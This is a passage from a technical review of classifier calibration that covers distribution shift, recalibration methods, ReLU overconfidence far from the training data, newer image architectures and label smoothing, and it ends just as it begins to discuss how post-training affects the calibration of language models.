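- Variational inference, an approximate Bayesian method that learns a distribution for each weight instead of a single value.
- Versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer.
- Deep ensembles of ten networks.

Accuracy and calibration worsened for every method as the corruption became more intense. The table gives the ECE quartiles over all 80 combinations, in per cent. Since ECE rises with intensity, the lower quartile mostly reflects mild corruption and the upper quartile severe corruption.

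| Method | CIFAR-10, lower | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper | ImageNet, lower | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected network | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Last-layer dropout | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational inference | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
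| Last-layer variational inference | 5.8 | 13.5 | 27.5 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 14.8 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling still helped on these images, but its benefit shrank as the damage increased. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the lower quartile of the ECE by 61%, but the upper quartile by only 38%. On ImageNet the reductions were 46% and 21%.

A single temperature can't calibrate a network on both clean and damaged images if accuracy falls faster than confidence. In the earlier two-class example, a logit difference of 2.2 matches an accuracy of 90%. If damage lowers the accuracy to 70% but leaves the logits unchanged, the difference must shrink to 0.85 to match, which requires a temperature 2.6 times as high.

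Under mild corruption, dropout had a lower ECE than ensembles on both datasets. Under severe corruption, ensembles were clearly the best method and also had the highest accuracy. Dropout looks less good on ImageNet by the Brier score, a proper loss. Its median was 0.754, worse than the uncorrected network's 0.733 and the ensemble's 0.667.

An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage could come from size alone. To test this, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks. The wider networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium and severe corruption. Ensembles continued to improve up to 50 members, but five members gave most of the gain.

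The ranking was different on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Ovadia and colleagues rotated or moved sideways. Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on the original test digits but by far the best Brier score under strong shift. However, they had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet or in text networks. They concluded that rankings on MNIST don't predict rankings on other tasks.

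### Advertising data

Ovadia and colleagues also tested networks that predict whether someone will click on an online advertisement. The dataset has 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they randomized each categorical value with a fixed probability, which they raised to make the shift stronger.

Here temperature scaling made calibration worse, raising the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. It also worsened the Brier score. One possible explanation is that the network was slightly underconfident on the original data, since it saw each training example only once. The fitted temperature would then be below 1, which would add to any overconfidence on the shifted data.

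Ensembles had the best Brier score over most of the range, but dropout scored better once more than about 60% of the categorical values were random. Dropout also had the lowest median ECE, at 8.5% versus 10.0% for ensembles. The strong results for ensembles on images therefore don't hold for every kind of data and every measure.

### Natural shifts

Many real changes in the data, unlike artificial damage, don't make images visibly worse. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained networks to recognize broad categories such as "dog" and tested them on subtypes missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds. The photographs were normal and still belonged to known categories. The table gives their results for a 50-layer ResNet, in per cent, with familiar subtypes first and new ones second.

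| Dataset | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 25 categories | 91.0 → 60.7 | 93.4 → 82.3 | 2.5 → 21.7 |
| Living things, 17 categories | 89.2 → 56.8 | 93.4 → 84.4 | 4.5 → 27.6 |
| Objects, 26 categories | 84.0 → 45.3 | 88.1 → 71.8 | 4.4 → 26.5 |
| Species, 25 biological orders | 76.2 → 63.6 | 86.6 → 82.9 | 10.3 → 19.3 |

When accuracy falls more than confidence under distribution shift, overconfidence grows by the difference, just as it does between training and test data. On the 25 ImageNet categories, accuracy fell by about 30 percentage points but confidence fell by only 11, which added nearly 20 points to the original overconfidence of 2.4.

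Su and colleagues then applied ImageNet-C corruptions to the familiar subtypes, at intensities that reduced accuracy as much as the new subtypes did. Confidence fell by 17.3 points on average under corruption, compared with 9.9 points for new subtypes. Blur and noise probably weaken all the features a network detects, while a sharp photograph of an unfamiliar animal can contain strong features of the wrong category. Tests on corrupted images may therefore underestimate overconfidence under other shifts. Temperature scaling and vector scaling, fitted on familiar subtypes, reduced the difference in calibration but did not eliminate it.

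Some natural test sets exaggerate overconfidence because researchers chose images that networks misclassify. Even a perfectly calibrated network would look overconfident on a collection of its own mistakes. ImageNet-A, one of the sets in *Beyond Overconfidence*, contains 7,500 photographs selected because 50-layer ResNets misclassified them.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* covers a wider range of natural shifts, with 420 networks and eight tasks. The shifts include new scanners for mammograms, different tissue stains and wildlife cameras in new places. The most effective correction for single networks was to add texture photographs, unrelated to the task, to the data for fitting the temperature. Each texture photograph is labelled with equal probabilities for all classes. About one for every ten ordinary images worked well, even for medical images.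 Temperature scaling with these photographs did at least as well as a more complicated method designed for shifted data.

The texture photographs raise the fitted temperature because their loss is lowest when the probabilities are equal. A higher temperature helps when a shift has made the network overconfident, but it can make the network underconfident on the original data. On several tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on the original test set. The texture photographs also often worsened the calibration of ensembles on shifted data.

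### Recalibration without new labels

Developers can fit a new temperature if they have labels for the new data. Often they have only the inputs, which aren't enough to determine the new accuracy. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that accuracy on new data can be worked out only if the original data and the new inputs together determine the new label probabilities. This always requires an assumption about the shift, so no method works for every kind of shift.

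*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* proves a similar limit for calibration. Any method that uses only labelled original data and unlabelled new data has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in some case. Suppose a network is right 25% of the time on one new dataset and 75% on another, and the two datasets' inputs look exactly alike. A confidence of 0.5 is wrong by 0.25 on both, and any other confidence is wrong by more on one of them.

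A common assumption is covariate shift, which means that the inputs change but the probability of each label for a given input does not. Developers can then weight each original example by

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

and fit the correction on the weighted data. In the example with the dirty lens, suppose that the share of blurred photographs rises from 50% to 90%. Blurred photographs get a weight of 1.8 and sharp ones a weight of 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 0.65 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.68, which is the right confidence for the new data.

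The weighted loss on the original data equals the loss on the new data if the weights are exact and every kind of new input also occurs in the original data, since no weight can make up for missing examples. In practice, developers have to estimate the weights, which is difficult for images. A few examples with very large weights can also dominate the fit.

Multicalibration can also preserve calibration under shift. For example, a classifier that is calibrated separately on sharp and on blurred photographs stays calibrated when their proportions change. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this to covariate shift in general, provided that the functions that define the groups can closely approximate $w(x)$.

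Matching the whole distribution of inputs is more than calibration needs. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved that under covariate shift, the class frequencies for each output $p$ stay the same exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[P(Y = y \mid X) \mid f(X) = p\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[P(Y = y \mid X) \mid f(X) = p\bigr]$$

for every class $y$. In other words, the inputs that receive a given output must be equally difficult on average before and after the shift. This fails when the share of blurred photographs rises, but it would hold if a new camera changed only the colours and the classifier's accuracy didn't depend on colour.

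Dong and colleagues turned the condition into a penalty that they add to cross-entropy during training, using unlabelled images from the new source. They trained a LeNet on handwritten digits and tested it on SVHN house numbers. Its ECE was 61.9% without correction, 61.3% with temperature scaling fitted on the original data and 21.5% with the penalty. With labels from the new source, it was 1.0%. The error with the penalty probably remains large because the penalty needs an estimate of $P(Y \mid X)$ for the house numbers, which comes from a classifier whose only labels were for handwritten digits.

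Under label shift, the class frequencies change, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes the usual correction, which multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the new to the old class frequency and rescales the results to sum to 1. For example, if the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 30%, a predicted probability of 0.5 becomes 0.79.

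The correction needs well-calibrated initial probabilities and an estimate of the new class frequencies. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) uses the same kind of ratio to estimate the calibration error, and requires every class in the new data to occur in the original data.

Other methods estimate the accuracy on the new data, then adjust confidence to match. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) proposes such a correction for graph networks and acknowledges that the correction is only as reliable as the accuracy estimate.

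Even a few labels from the new task may be more useful than a doubtful assumption. In a comparison of language models that grade answers, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* reports a harm rate of 0.09 for temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task, and 0.34 for Platt scaling fitted on the original task. Platt scaling also adds a constant to the logit, so the new labels may not account for the whole difference.

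### Inputs that belong to no known class

None of these corrections helps when the right answer is not among the network's classes. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on articles from ten of the twenty topics in a newsgroup collection, then tested them on articles about the other ten and on text from an unrelated collection. Temperature scaling hardly increased the networks' uncertainty on the unfamiliar topics. Only ensembles were consistently more uncertain about unfamiliar topics than about familiar ones.

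Ensembles also did best on a genetic task in which networks learned to recognize ten classes of bacteria and were then tested on a mixture of these and 60 other classes. But even with ensembles, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured networks' confidence on images unrelated to their training data. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on CIFAR-10 test images, 80% on house numbers and 83% on smoothed random noise. With ten classes, the ideal confidence on noise is 10%.

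They then trained networks to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the image they could find near each one that drew the highest confidence. Average confidence fell to 10% on noise and 26% on images of house numbers, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. But it stayed at 76% on photographs from CIFAR-100, which look much more like the training data.

### Certainty far from the data

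Hein and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network's confidence approaches 1 as the input moves far from the data in almost any direction. The network divides the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the logits are linear functions of the input plus constants. Networks with convolutions, residual connections and pooling also have this structure.

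Consider a two-class network with a single input $x$, trained on values between 0 and 2. Let the difference between its two logits be

$$g(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, 2 - x)$$

This equals $x - 2$ below 0, $2x - 2$ between 0 and 2, and $x$ above 2. At the edge of the training data, $x = 2$, the confidence is 0.88. Beyond the edge, the function keeps increasing linearly, so the confidence rises to 0.98 at $x = 4$ and 0.99995 at $x = 10$, although there is no training data there. With a temperature of 5, the confidence still reaches 0.99995, but at $x = 50$.

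With many inputs, take any point $x$ and move away from the origin through the points $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ increasing. The regions are convex, so this path can't leave a region and later return to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the path eventually stays in one. There the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$, where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. If class $k$ has the largest $v_k \cdot x$, its probability is

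$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} \exp\bigl(\alpha\,(v_l - v_k) \cdot x + a_l - a_k\bigr)}$$

Every $(v_l - v_k) \cdot x$ is negative, so the sum vanishes and the probability approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same vector $v$ in any region, because their logits would then differ by a constant. Hein and colleagues consider this a very weak condition for a trained network. The theorem also excludes a negligible set of directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope. It makes no assumption about the loss or the training data, so it applies to well-calibrated networks too.

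A more important restriction is that the theorem requires unbounded inputs, so it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To test whether the result still matters for images, Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 1.5 for MNIST. When they moved the values back into the valid range, confidence was still above 95% for nearly all the images. Training on noise raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 to 45.3 but could not remove the effect.

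This behaviour comes from the architecture, not from the softmax or cross-entropy. Hein and colleagues show that a radial basis function network gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the training data, because its features approach zero there. Some approximate Bayesian methods also reduce confidence far from the data.

Many newer networks fall outside the theorem because they contain layer normalization, which standardizes the signals in a layer separately for each input. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) studied infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained with squared loss in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. Without layer normalization, some training sets make the average output grow without limit far from the data. A single normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the average output bounded for every training set. In small networks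 with one input, the outputs continued in a straight line beyond the data without normalization but levelled off with it. Bounded logits keep confidence below 1, but it can still be high. With two classes, a difference of 10 between the logits gives a confidence of 0.99995.

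## Newer image architectures

The overconfident networks of 2017 were convolutional, and developers trained most of them from scratch on a single dataset. Many image models released since 2020 behave differently. Several are well calibrated without correction, and some of the most accurate are underconfident. The change could come from new architectures, pretraining on much larger datasets, or training recipes that no longer use plain cross-entropy. The first large comparison supported the architectural explanation, but later studies have weakened it and strengthened the case for training recipes.

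### The best-calibrated models of 2021

Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image models from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 shifted versions of it. The models ranged in age from AlexNet (2012) to vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't rely on convolution. They included several kinds of ResNet, such as BiT, which is pretrained on large labelled datasets, and SimCLR, which is pretrained on unlabelled images. They also included CLIP, which learns to match images with captions and classifies an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. Every model except CLIP finished its training on ImageNet.

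Vision transformers, MLP-Mixers and BiT models were more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the ImageNet networks that Guo and colleagues had tested. The three families overlapped before temperature scaling but separated after it. At the same accuracy, vision transformers then had a lower ECE than BiT models, and BiT models had a lower ECE than SimCLR models. After scaling, the BiT results also agreed with those for the 2017 ResNets, which suggests that the two generations of ResNet differed mainly in average confidence.

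Minderer and colleagues found that the two best-calibrated families both lacked convolutions, and that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining could explain the differences between families. They concluded, largely by elimination, that architecture is probably a major determinant of calibration.

### Size and pretraining data

Within most families, the larger models had a slightly higher ECE after temperature scaling, consistent with the size trend reported in 2017, but were also much more accurate. For example, the larger of two vision transformers had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, compared with 19.4% and 0.010 for the smaller one. Changing the size of a BiT model could improve its accuracy or its calibration, but could not make it match a vision transformer on both.

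Minderer and colleagues also asked which model a hospital should prefer if it can refer uncertain cases to a physician at a fixed cost. They compared two BiT models, one of which had an error rate 8 percentage points lower but an ECE 0.009 higher. This more accurate model was cheaper at every referral rate up to 70%. A small increase in ECE is therefore a poor reason to reject a larger model, at least under this simple cost structure.

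Pretraining BiT models on more images made them more accurate but did not consistently raise or lower their ECE after temperature scaling. With 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pretraining images, the ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for a 50-layer ResNet, and 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236 for a wider 101-layer ResNet.

These models were also pretrained for different lengths of time, so Minderer and colleagues varied pretraining length and the number of images separately. The number of images still had no significant effect on calibration. Longer pretraining lowered the larger ResNet's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 0.019 to 0.028.

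All the models had some pretraining and were then trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so the experiment shows only that adding more pretraining data made little difference to calibration on ImageNet. It does not show whether pretraining has an effect compared with training from scratch. Temperature scaling also removes any effect that pretraining had on average confidence.

### How the number of bins can reverse the trend

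An ECE of 0.0185 is small enough for sampling noise to matter. Minderer and colleagues divided 40,000 test images into 100 bins of 400. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, chance produces an average gap between confidence and accuracy of about 0.020 in a bin where half of the predictions are correct, and about 0.009 where 95% are correct. With 15 bins, these gaps would be about 0.008 and 0.003.

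Minderer and colleagues derived the size of this bias for a version of the ECE that squares the gap in each bin. Let $A$ be 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let $C$ be the confidence. In a bin with $n_i$ predictions, the squared gap is too large on average by

$$\frac{1}{n_i}\bigl(\text{Var}[A] + \text{Var}[C] - 2\,\text{Cov}[C, A]\bigr)$$

Accurate models have less bias, partly because $\text{Var}[A]$ is small when accuracy is close to 1, and partly because their confidence tends to be more closely related to whether their predictions are correct.

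Using more bins raises the ECE most for the least accurate models, so the more accurate BiT models appeared worse calibrated with few bins but better calibrated with many. Minderer and colleagues warn that studies can reach opposite conclusions depending on the number of bins. They recommend considering ECE and error rate together, because the models with the best combinations of the two rarely changed with the number of bins. The relationships between model families also held for the Brier score and cross-entropy, which don't need bins.

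The bias can't explain why larger models had a higher ECE in the main comparison, since it makes their measured ECE lower relative to that of smaller models. But it could hide a small increase in ECE with more pretraining data, because the models pretrained on more data were more accurate.

### Larger models under distribution shift

Under severe image corruption, the effect of size reversed in most families, and the larger models were better calibrated, particularly after temperature scaling on clean images. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers lost calibration more slowly than the other families, whereas the calibration of the older networks studied by Ovadia and colleagues had deteriorated rapidly. The families with the best combinations of accuracy and ECE on ImageNet remained the best under natural distribution shifts.

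Higher accuracy probably explains part of this reversal. Larger models make fewer mistakes on damaged images, so their confidence can exceed their accuracy by less. Minderer and colleagues found a strong correlation between error rate and ECE across the shifted datasets.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) shows the same reversal in newer models. It tests ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows many design and training choices from transformers, and DeiT3, a vision transformer with an improved training recipe. The test datasets include ImageNet and ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes. The table gives the ECE without temperature scaling.

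| Size | ConvNeXt, ImageNet | ConvNeXt, ImageNet-R | DeiT3, ImageNet | DeiT3, ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.021 | 0.073 | – | – |
| Small | 0.022 | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Base | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.041 |
| Large | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| Huge | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.041 | 0.037 |

Larger ConvNeXt models had a higher ECE on ImageNet but mostly a lower one on ImageNet-R. Vishniakov and colleagues describe the base-size versions as slightly underconfident, and a distribution shift that pushes models towards overconfidence can lower an underconfident model's ECE. These figures may therefore overstate how robust the larger models' calibration is.

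### Underconfident models

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found much stronger underconfidence. It compared three established designs (a ResNet, a vision transformer and a Swin transformer) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA). BEiT and EVA are transformers pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. All three newer models were also pretrained on a collection about ten times the size of ImageNet.

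The newer models were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the vision transformer. The reliability diagrams of the newer models lay above the diagonal. If ConvNeXt was underconfident in every bin, its average confidence was about 77%.

Temperature scaling easily corrected this, lowering ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021. ConvNeXt, initially the worse calibrated of the two, ended up slightly better calibrated. More flexible corrections, based on isotonic regression and splines, lowered the ECE further on ImageNet. Temperature scaling hardly improved the Swin transformer's calibration, however.

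These results appear to contradict those of Minderer and colleagues, who found that accuracy and calibration had improved together. But most of the miscalibration in ConvNeXt was uniform underconfidence, which a single temperature can remove. Minderer and colleagues' EfficientNet models were also strongly underconfident on ImageNet. These models had learned partly from another network's predicted labels and were the only family in the study that used label smoothing.

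### Why shift lowers the error and recalibration raises it

As corruption intensified, ECE rose steadily in the older models but fell in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, even though their accuracy fell too. Natural shifts had a similar effect. On ImageNet-V2, a newer test set collected in the same way as the original, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones.

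This happens because a shift usually lowers accuracy more than confidence. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 86% and an average confidence of 77% on clean images. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 60% and its confidence to 58%, its underconfidence shrinks from 9 percentage points to 2. The shift pushes the model toward overconfidence, which offsets most of its original underconfidence without making it better at estimating its own uncertainty.

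Recalibration removes the original underconfidence and so prevents the cancellation. If a correction fitted on clean images raises confidence by 9 points everywhere, the model is perfectly calibrated on clean images but overconfident by 7 points on the corrupted ones. More generally, let $u$ be the underconfidence on clean images and $s$ the amount by which accuracy falls more than confidence. The size of the error on shifted images is about $|s - u|$ without correction and $s$ with it. Recalibration therefore does harm once $s$ exceeds $u/2$. (This is only approximate, because temperature scaling doesn't change every confidence by the same amount.)

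The threshold explains why recalibration can fail under a fairly mild shift. Temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at the fourth of five corruption levels and by 0.034 at the fifth. The corrections also raised EVA's ECE on ImageNet-V2. They still lowered ConvNeXt's ECE on ImageNet-V2 but raised it on ImageNet-A, whose photographs are much harder to classify. On both datasets, they still lowered the ECE of the older ResNet and vision transformer, which the shifts made more overconfident.

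*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling also had mixed effects on networks for satellite images, lowering the ECE on corrupted images for some and raising it for others. For several of these networks, the effect grew with the intensity of the corruption.

A drop in ECE under shift isn't enough reason to choose an underconfident model, because the cancellation is complete at only one intensity of shift. At other intensities, the model is either underconfident or overconfident. The newer models also had an advantage that doesn't depend on cancellation. Their confidence matched their falling accuracy better than that of the older models, and they had a lower ECE under severe shift even after recalibration. For this reason, Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling, despite its high initial ECE.

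### Medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images. The datasets contained 780 breast ultrasound images, 5,586 chest X-rays, 10,015 photographs of skin lesions and 109,309 retinal scans. They started each network from ImageNet weights and trained only a new final layer at first, then the whole network, with smaller steps in the early layers.

On all four datasets, the two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers. Hekler and colleagues suggest that this is because convolutional networks can detect both fine and coarse patterns, because the edge and texture detectors they learn from ImageNet remain useful in medicine, and because their focus on local patterns suits images taken in a standard way, where the signs of disease are often subtle.

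They didn't test these reasons separately. The convolutional networks also made fewer mistakes, which leaves less room for overconfidence, so their better calibration may be partly due to their higher accuracy. The ultrasound comparison is especially uncertain because its test set contains only a fraction of the 780 images, too few to reliably detect small calibration errors.

When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the skin images, ECE rose with the error rate in every network, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. The same designs had shown the opposite pattern on ImageNet. They conclude that the earlier pattern came from the training, particularly extensive pretraining on similar images, and not from the architecture. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images, well below that of the older ResNet, so its design may help somewhat.

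### The same architecture with different results

Vishniakov and colleagues dispute the role that Minderer and colleagues gave to architecture. The 2021 study compared vision transformers with ResNets, an older design with older training methods. ConvNeXt allows a fairer comparison. At the base size, ConvNeXt and DeiT3 both had an accuracy of 85.5% and similar computing requirements, but the ECE was 0.025 for ConvNeXt and 0.043 for DeiT3. Networks without convolutions are therefore not always better calibrated.

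CLIP versions of both architectures were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.085 for ConvNeXt and 0.073 for the vision transformer. The ECE thus depended more on the training, which changed it by 0.03 to 0.06, than on the architecture, which changed it by less than 0.02. The CLIP models were also far less accurate on ImageNet, at about 67%, so their confidence could exceed their accuracy by more. Larger CLIP models trained on five times as much data had an ECE of only 0.017 to 0.031.

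Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, also found that neither CNNs nor transformers were clearly better calibrated. Calibration varied widely among transformers, with an ECE of 0.014 for a base-size vision transformer and 0.084 for a base-size Swin transformer. Both use self-attention, which lets a network combine information from different parts of an image, so self-attention alone doesn't ensure good calibration.

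Comparing the studies further weakens the case that architecture explains differences in calibration. All three tested base-size versions of ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection and fine-tuned on the standard one.

| Network | Study | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Pinto and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.029 |
| ConvNeXt | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.025 |
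| ConvNeXt | Hekler and colleagues | 86.2% | 0.094 |
| Vision transformer | Pinto and colleagues | 78.0% | 0.014 |
| Vision transformer | Vishniakov and colleagues | 85.5% | 0.043 |
| Vision transformer | Hekler and colleagues | 81.8% | 0.038 |

ConvNeXt's ECE varies more between studies than the two architectures' ECEs differ within any single study. Differences in binning are unlikely to explain this threefold difference. The accuracies suggest that the studies used different trained versions of the networks or prepared the images differently.

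Image preparation can have a large effect even when a model's architecture and weights stay the same. When Pinto and colleagues replaced their standard resizing and cropping with the settings recommended for each model, the ECE of the smallest BiT model fell from 0.035 to 0.016, and its accuracy rose from 74% to 80%.

### Label smoothing and mixup

The training recipe is a more specific explanation for underconfidence. Label smoothing lowers the target for the true class, and mixup blends pairs of images and their labels. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and blends the labels according to area. A network trained with any of these methods minimizes cross-entropy on altered labels, so the usual guarantee for a proper loss applies to those labels instead of the original ones.

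For label smoothing, it is easy to calculate what the altered loss favours. With $K$ classes and smoothing strength $\varepsilon$, the target becomes $(1 - \varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon/K$, where $y$ is the original label vector. Averaged over images whose true class probabilities are $q$, the target is $(1 - \varepsilon)\,q + \varepsilon/K$. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, so the expected loss is lowest when the network predicts

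$$p_k = (1 - \varepsilon)\,q_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 1,000 classes, a true probability of 0.8 becomes a prediction of 0.72. A network with 86% accuracy that minimized this loss exactly would be underconfident by about 0.086 on average, close to the ECE of 0.094 that Hekler and colleagues measured for ConvNeXt. The agreement may be a coincidence, since they didn't vary the training recipe and real networks don't reach the minimum of the expected loss. But the calculation shows that an ordinary amount of smoothing can produce underconfidence of this size.

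The smoothing is also the same for every image. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) points out that the smoothing ignores how much annotators disagree about each image. The network therefore learns to be less certain even about photographs that everyone would label the same way.

Minderer and colleagues trained one EfficientNet design with different amounts of label smoothing. Before temperature scaling, networks with some smoothing had the lowest ECE, and the best amount depended on how badly the test images were corrupted. After scaling, the network without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. Smoothing mainly lowered confidence, much as a high temperature would, but the amount was not fitted to held-out data.

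A larger study of natural shifts, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, supports this. Combining label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards a network for spreading its probability over more classes, gave the best uncorrected probabilities on shifted data. But such training methods gave no added benefit when the probabilities were corrected after training.

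### Separating the explanations

The most direct way to test how architecture affects calibration is to train different designs with the same recipe. *Impact of Regularization on Calibration and Robustness* (2024) describes such an experiment with a 50-layer ResNet and a small Swin transformer on ImageNet. With identical training and no regularization, the two models reached similar accuracy and were equally overconfident. According to the paper, earlier comparisons may have overstated the advantages of transformers because developers usually train transformers with label smoothing, mixup and CutMix.

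This experiment shows that a transformer can be as overconfident as a ResNet, but it covers only one pair of networks and doesn't fully explain the 2021 results. In those results, vision transformers had a lower ECE than BiT models after temperature scaling. Label smoothing doesn't explain this, since neither family used it. Other parts of the training recipe, such as weight decay and data augmentation, could have contributed, because temperature scaling doesn't remove every effect of training on calibration. Minderer and colleagues didn't train the two designs with a common recipe, so architecture also remains a possible cause.

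Pretraining matters more for shifted data than the null result on ImageNet suggests. Pinto and colleagues compared models with and without pretraining on the larger ImageNet collection:

| Network | ImageNet, without | ImageNet, with | ImageNet-R, without | ImageNet-R, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, base | 0.033 | 0.029 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| ConvNeXt, large | 0.039 | 0.023 | 0.085 | 0.030 |
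| Swin, base | 0.051 | 0.085 | 0.087 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, pretraining lowered the ECE of the ConvNeXt models but raised that of the Swin transformer. On ImageNet-R, it lowered the ECE of all three models by about two thirds or more. It also raised their accuracy there by more than 10 percentage points, which probably explains part of the drop in ECE.

Similarly, Roschewitz and colleagues found that across their eight tasks, classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than classifiers trained from scratch, on both original and shifted data and with every correction method. This is compatible with the null result of Minderer and colleagues, who compared different amounts of pretraining and then fine-tuned every model on more than a million images. When the final task has much less data, pretrained features may reduce overfitting, in which case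 the generalization-gap account of Carrell and colleagues would predict better calibration.

Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes of the underconfidence they observed, and say that separating them would require large-scale training experiments. Architecture is the least convincing explanation, because ConvNeXt's ECE can be 0.025 or 0.094, and its unusual behaviour under shift can disappear after fine-tuning on skin images. Methods that soften the labels are a more likely cause, since they lower confidence by design and the EfficientNet experiment confirmed the effect.

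## Large language models

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the start of a text, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Recent models have more than 100,000 possible tokens. Developers first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text, minimizing cross-entropy on each next token. They then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations.

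Pretraining is a good test of the earlier explanations because they predict different results. If size alone made networks overconfident, language models with billions of parameters should be among the worst calibrated. Pretraining uses most of the text only once, so a model's training loss stays close to its loss on new text. According to the train–test account of Carrell and colleagues, the model should therefore be well calibrated on new text, whatever its size.

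Nakkiran and colleagues note that developers of language models stop training before the validation loss rises, while developers of image classifiers often continue past that point. They say this is why image classifiers vary so much in calibration, while all the pretrained language models they tested were well calibrated when they answered without first reasoning in writing.

### Multiple-choice questions

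Calibration is easiest to check on multiple-choice questions, because the whole answer can be a single token such as "B". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on several sets of such questions. The largest models were well calibrated, and calibration improved with size in almost all cases, the opposite of the 2017 result for image networks. Calibration also improved when the prompt contained a few solved examples.

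These results depended on showing the models all the options, each labeled with a letter, before they chose one. Without the list, the probability of a right answer is divided among its possible wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse, because even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the pretrained GPT-4 as highly calibrated on part of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. After post-training, its calibration on the same questions was significantly worse.

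Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. They tested the post-trained versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format that users normally see. The post-training accuracies in the table are for the chat format.

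| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after, plain prompt | ECE after, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
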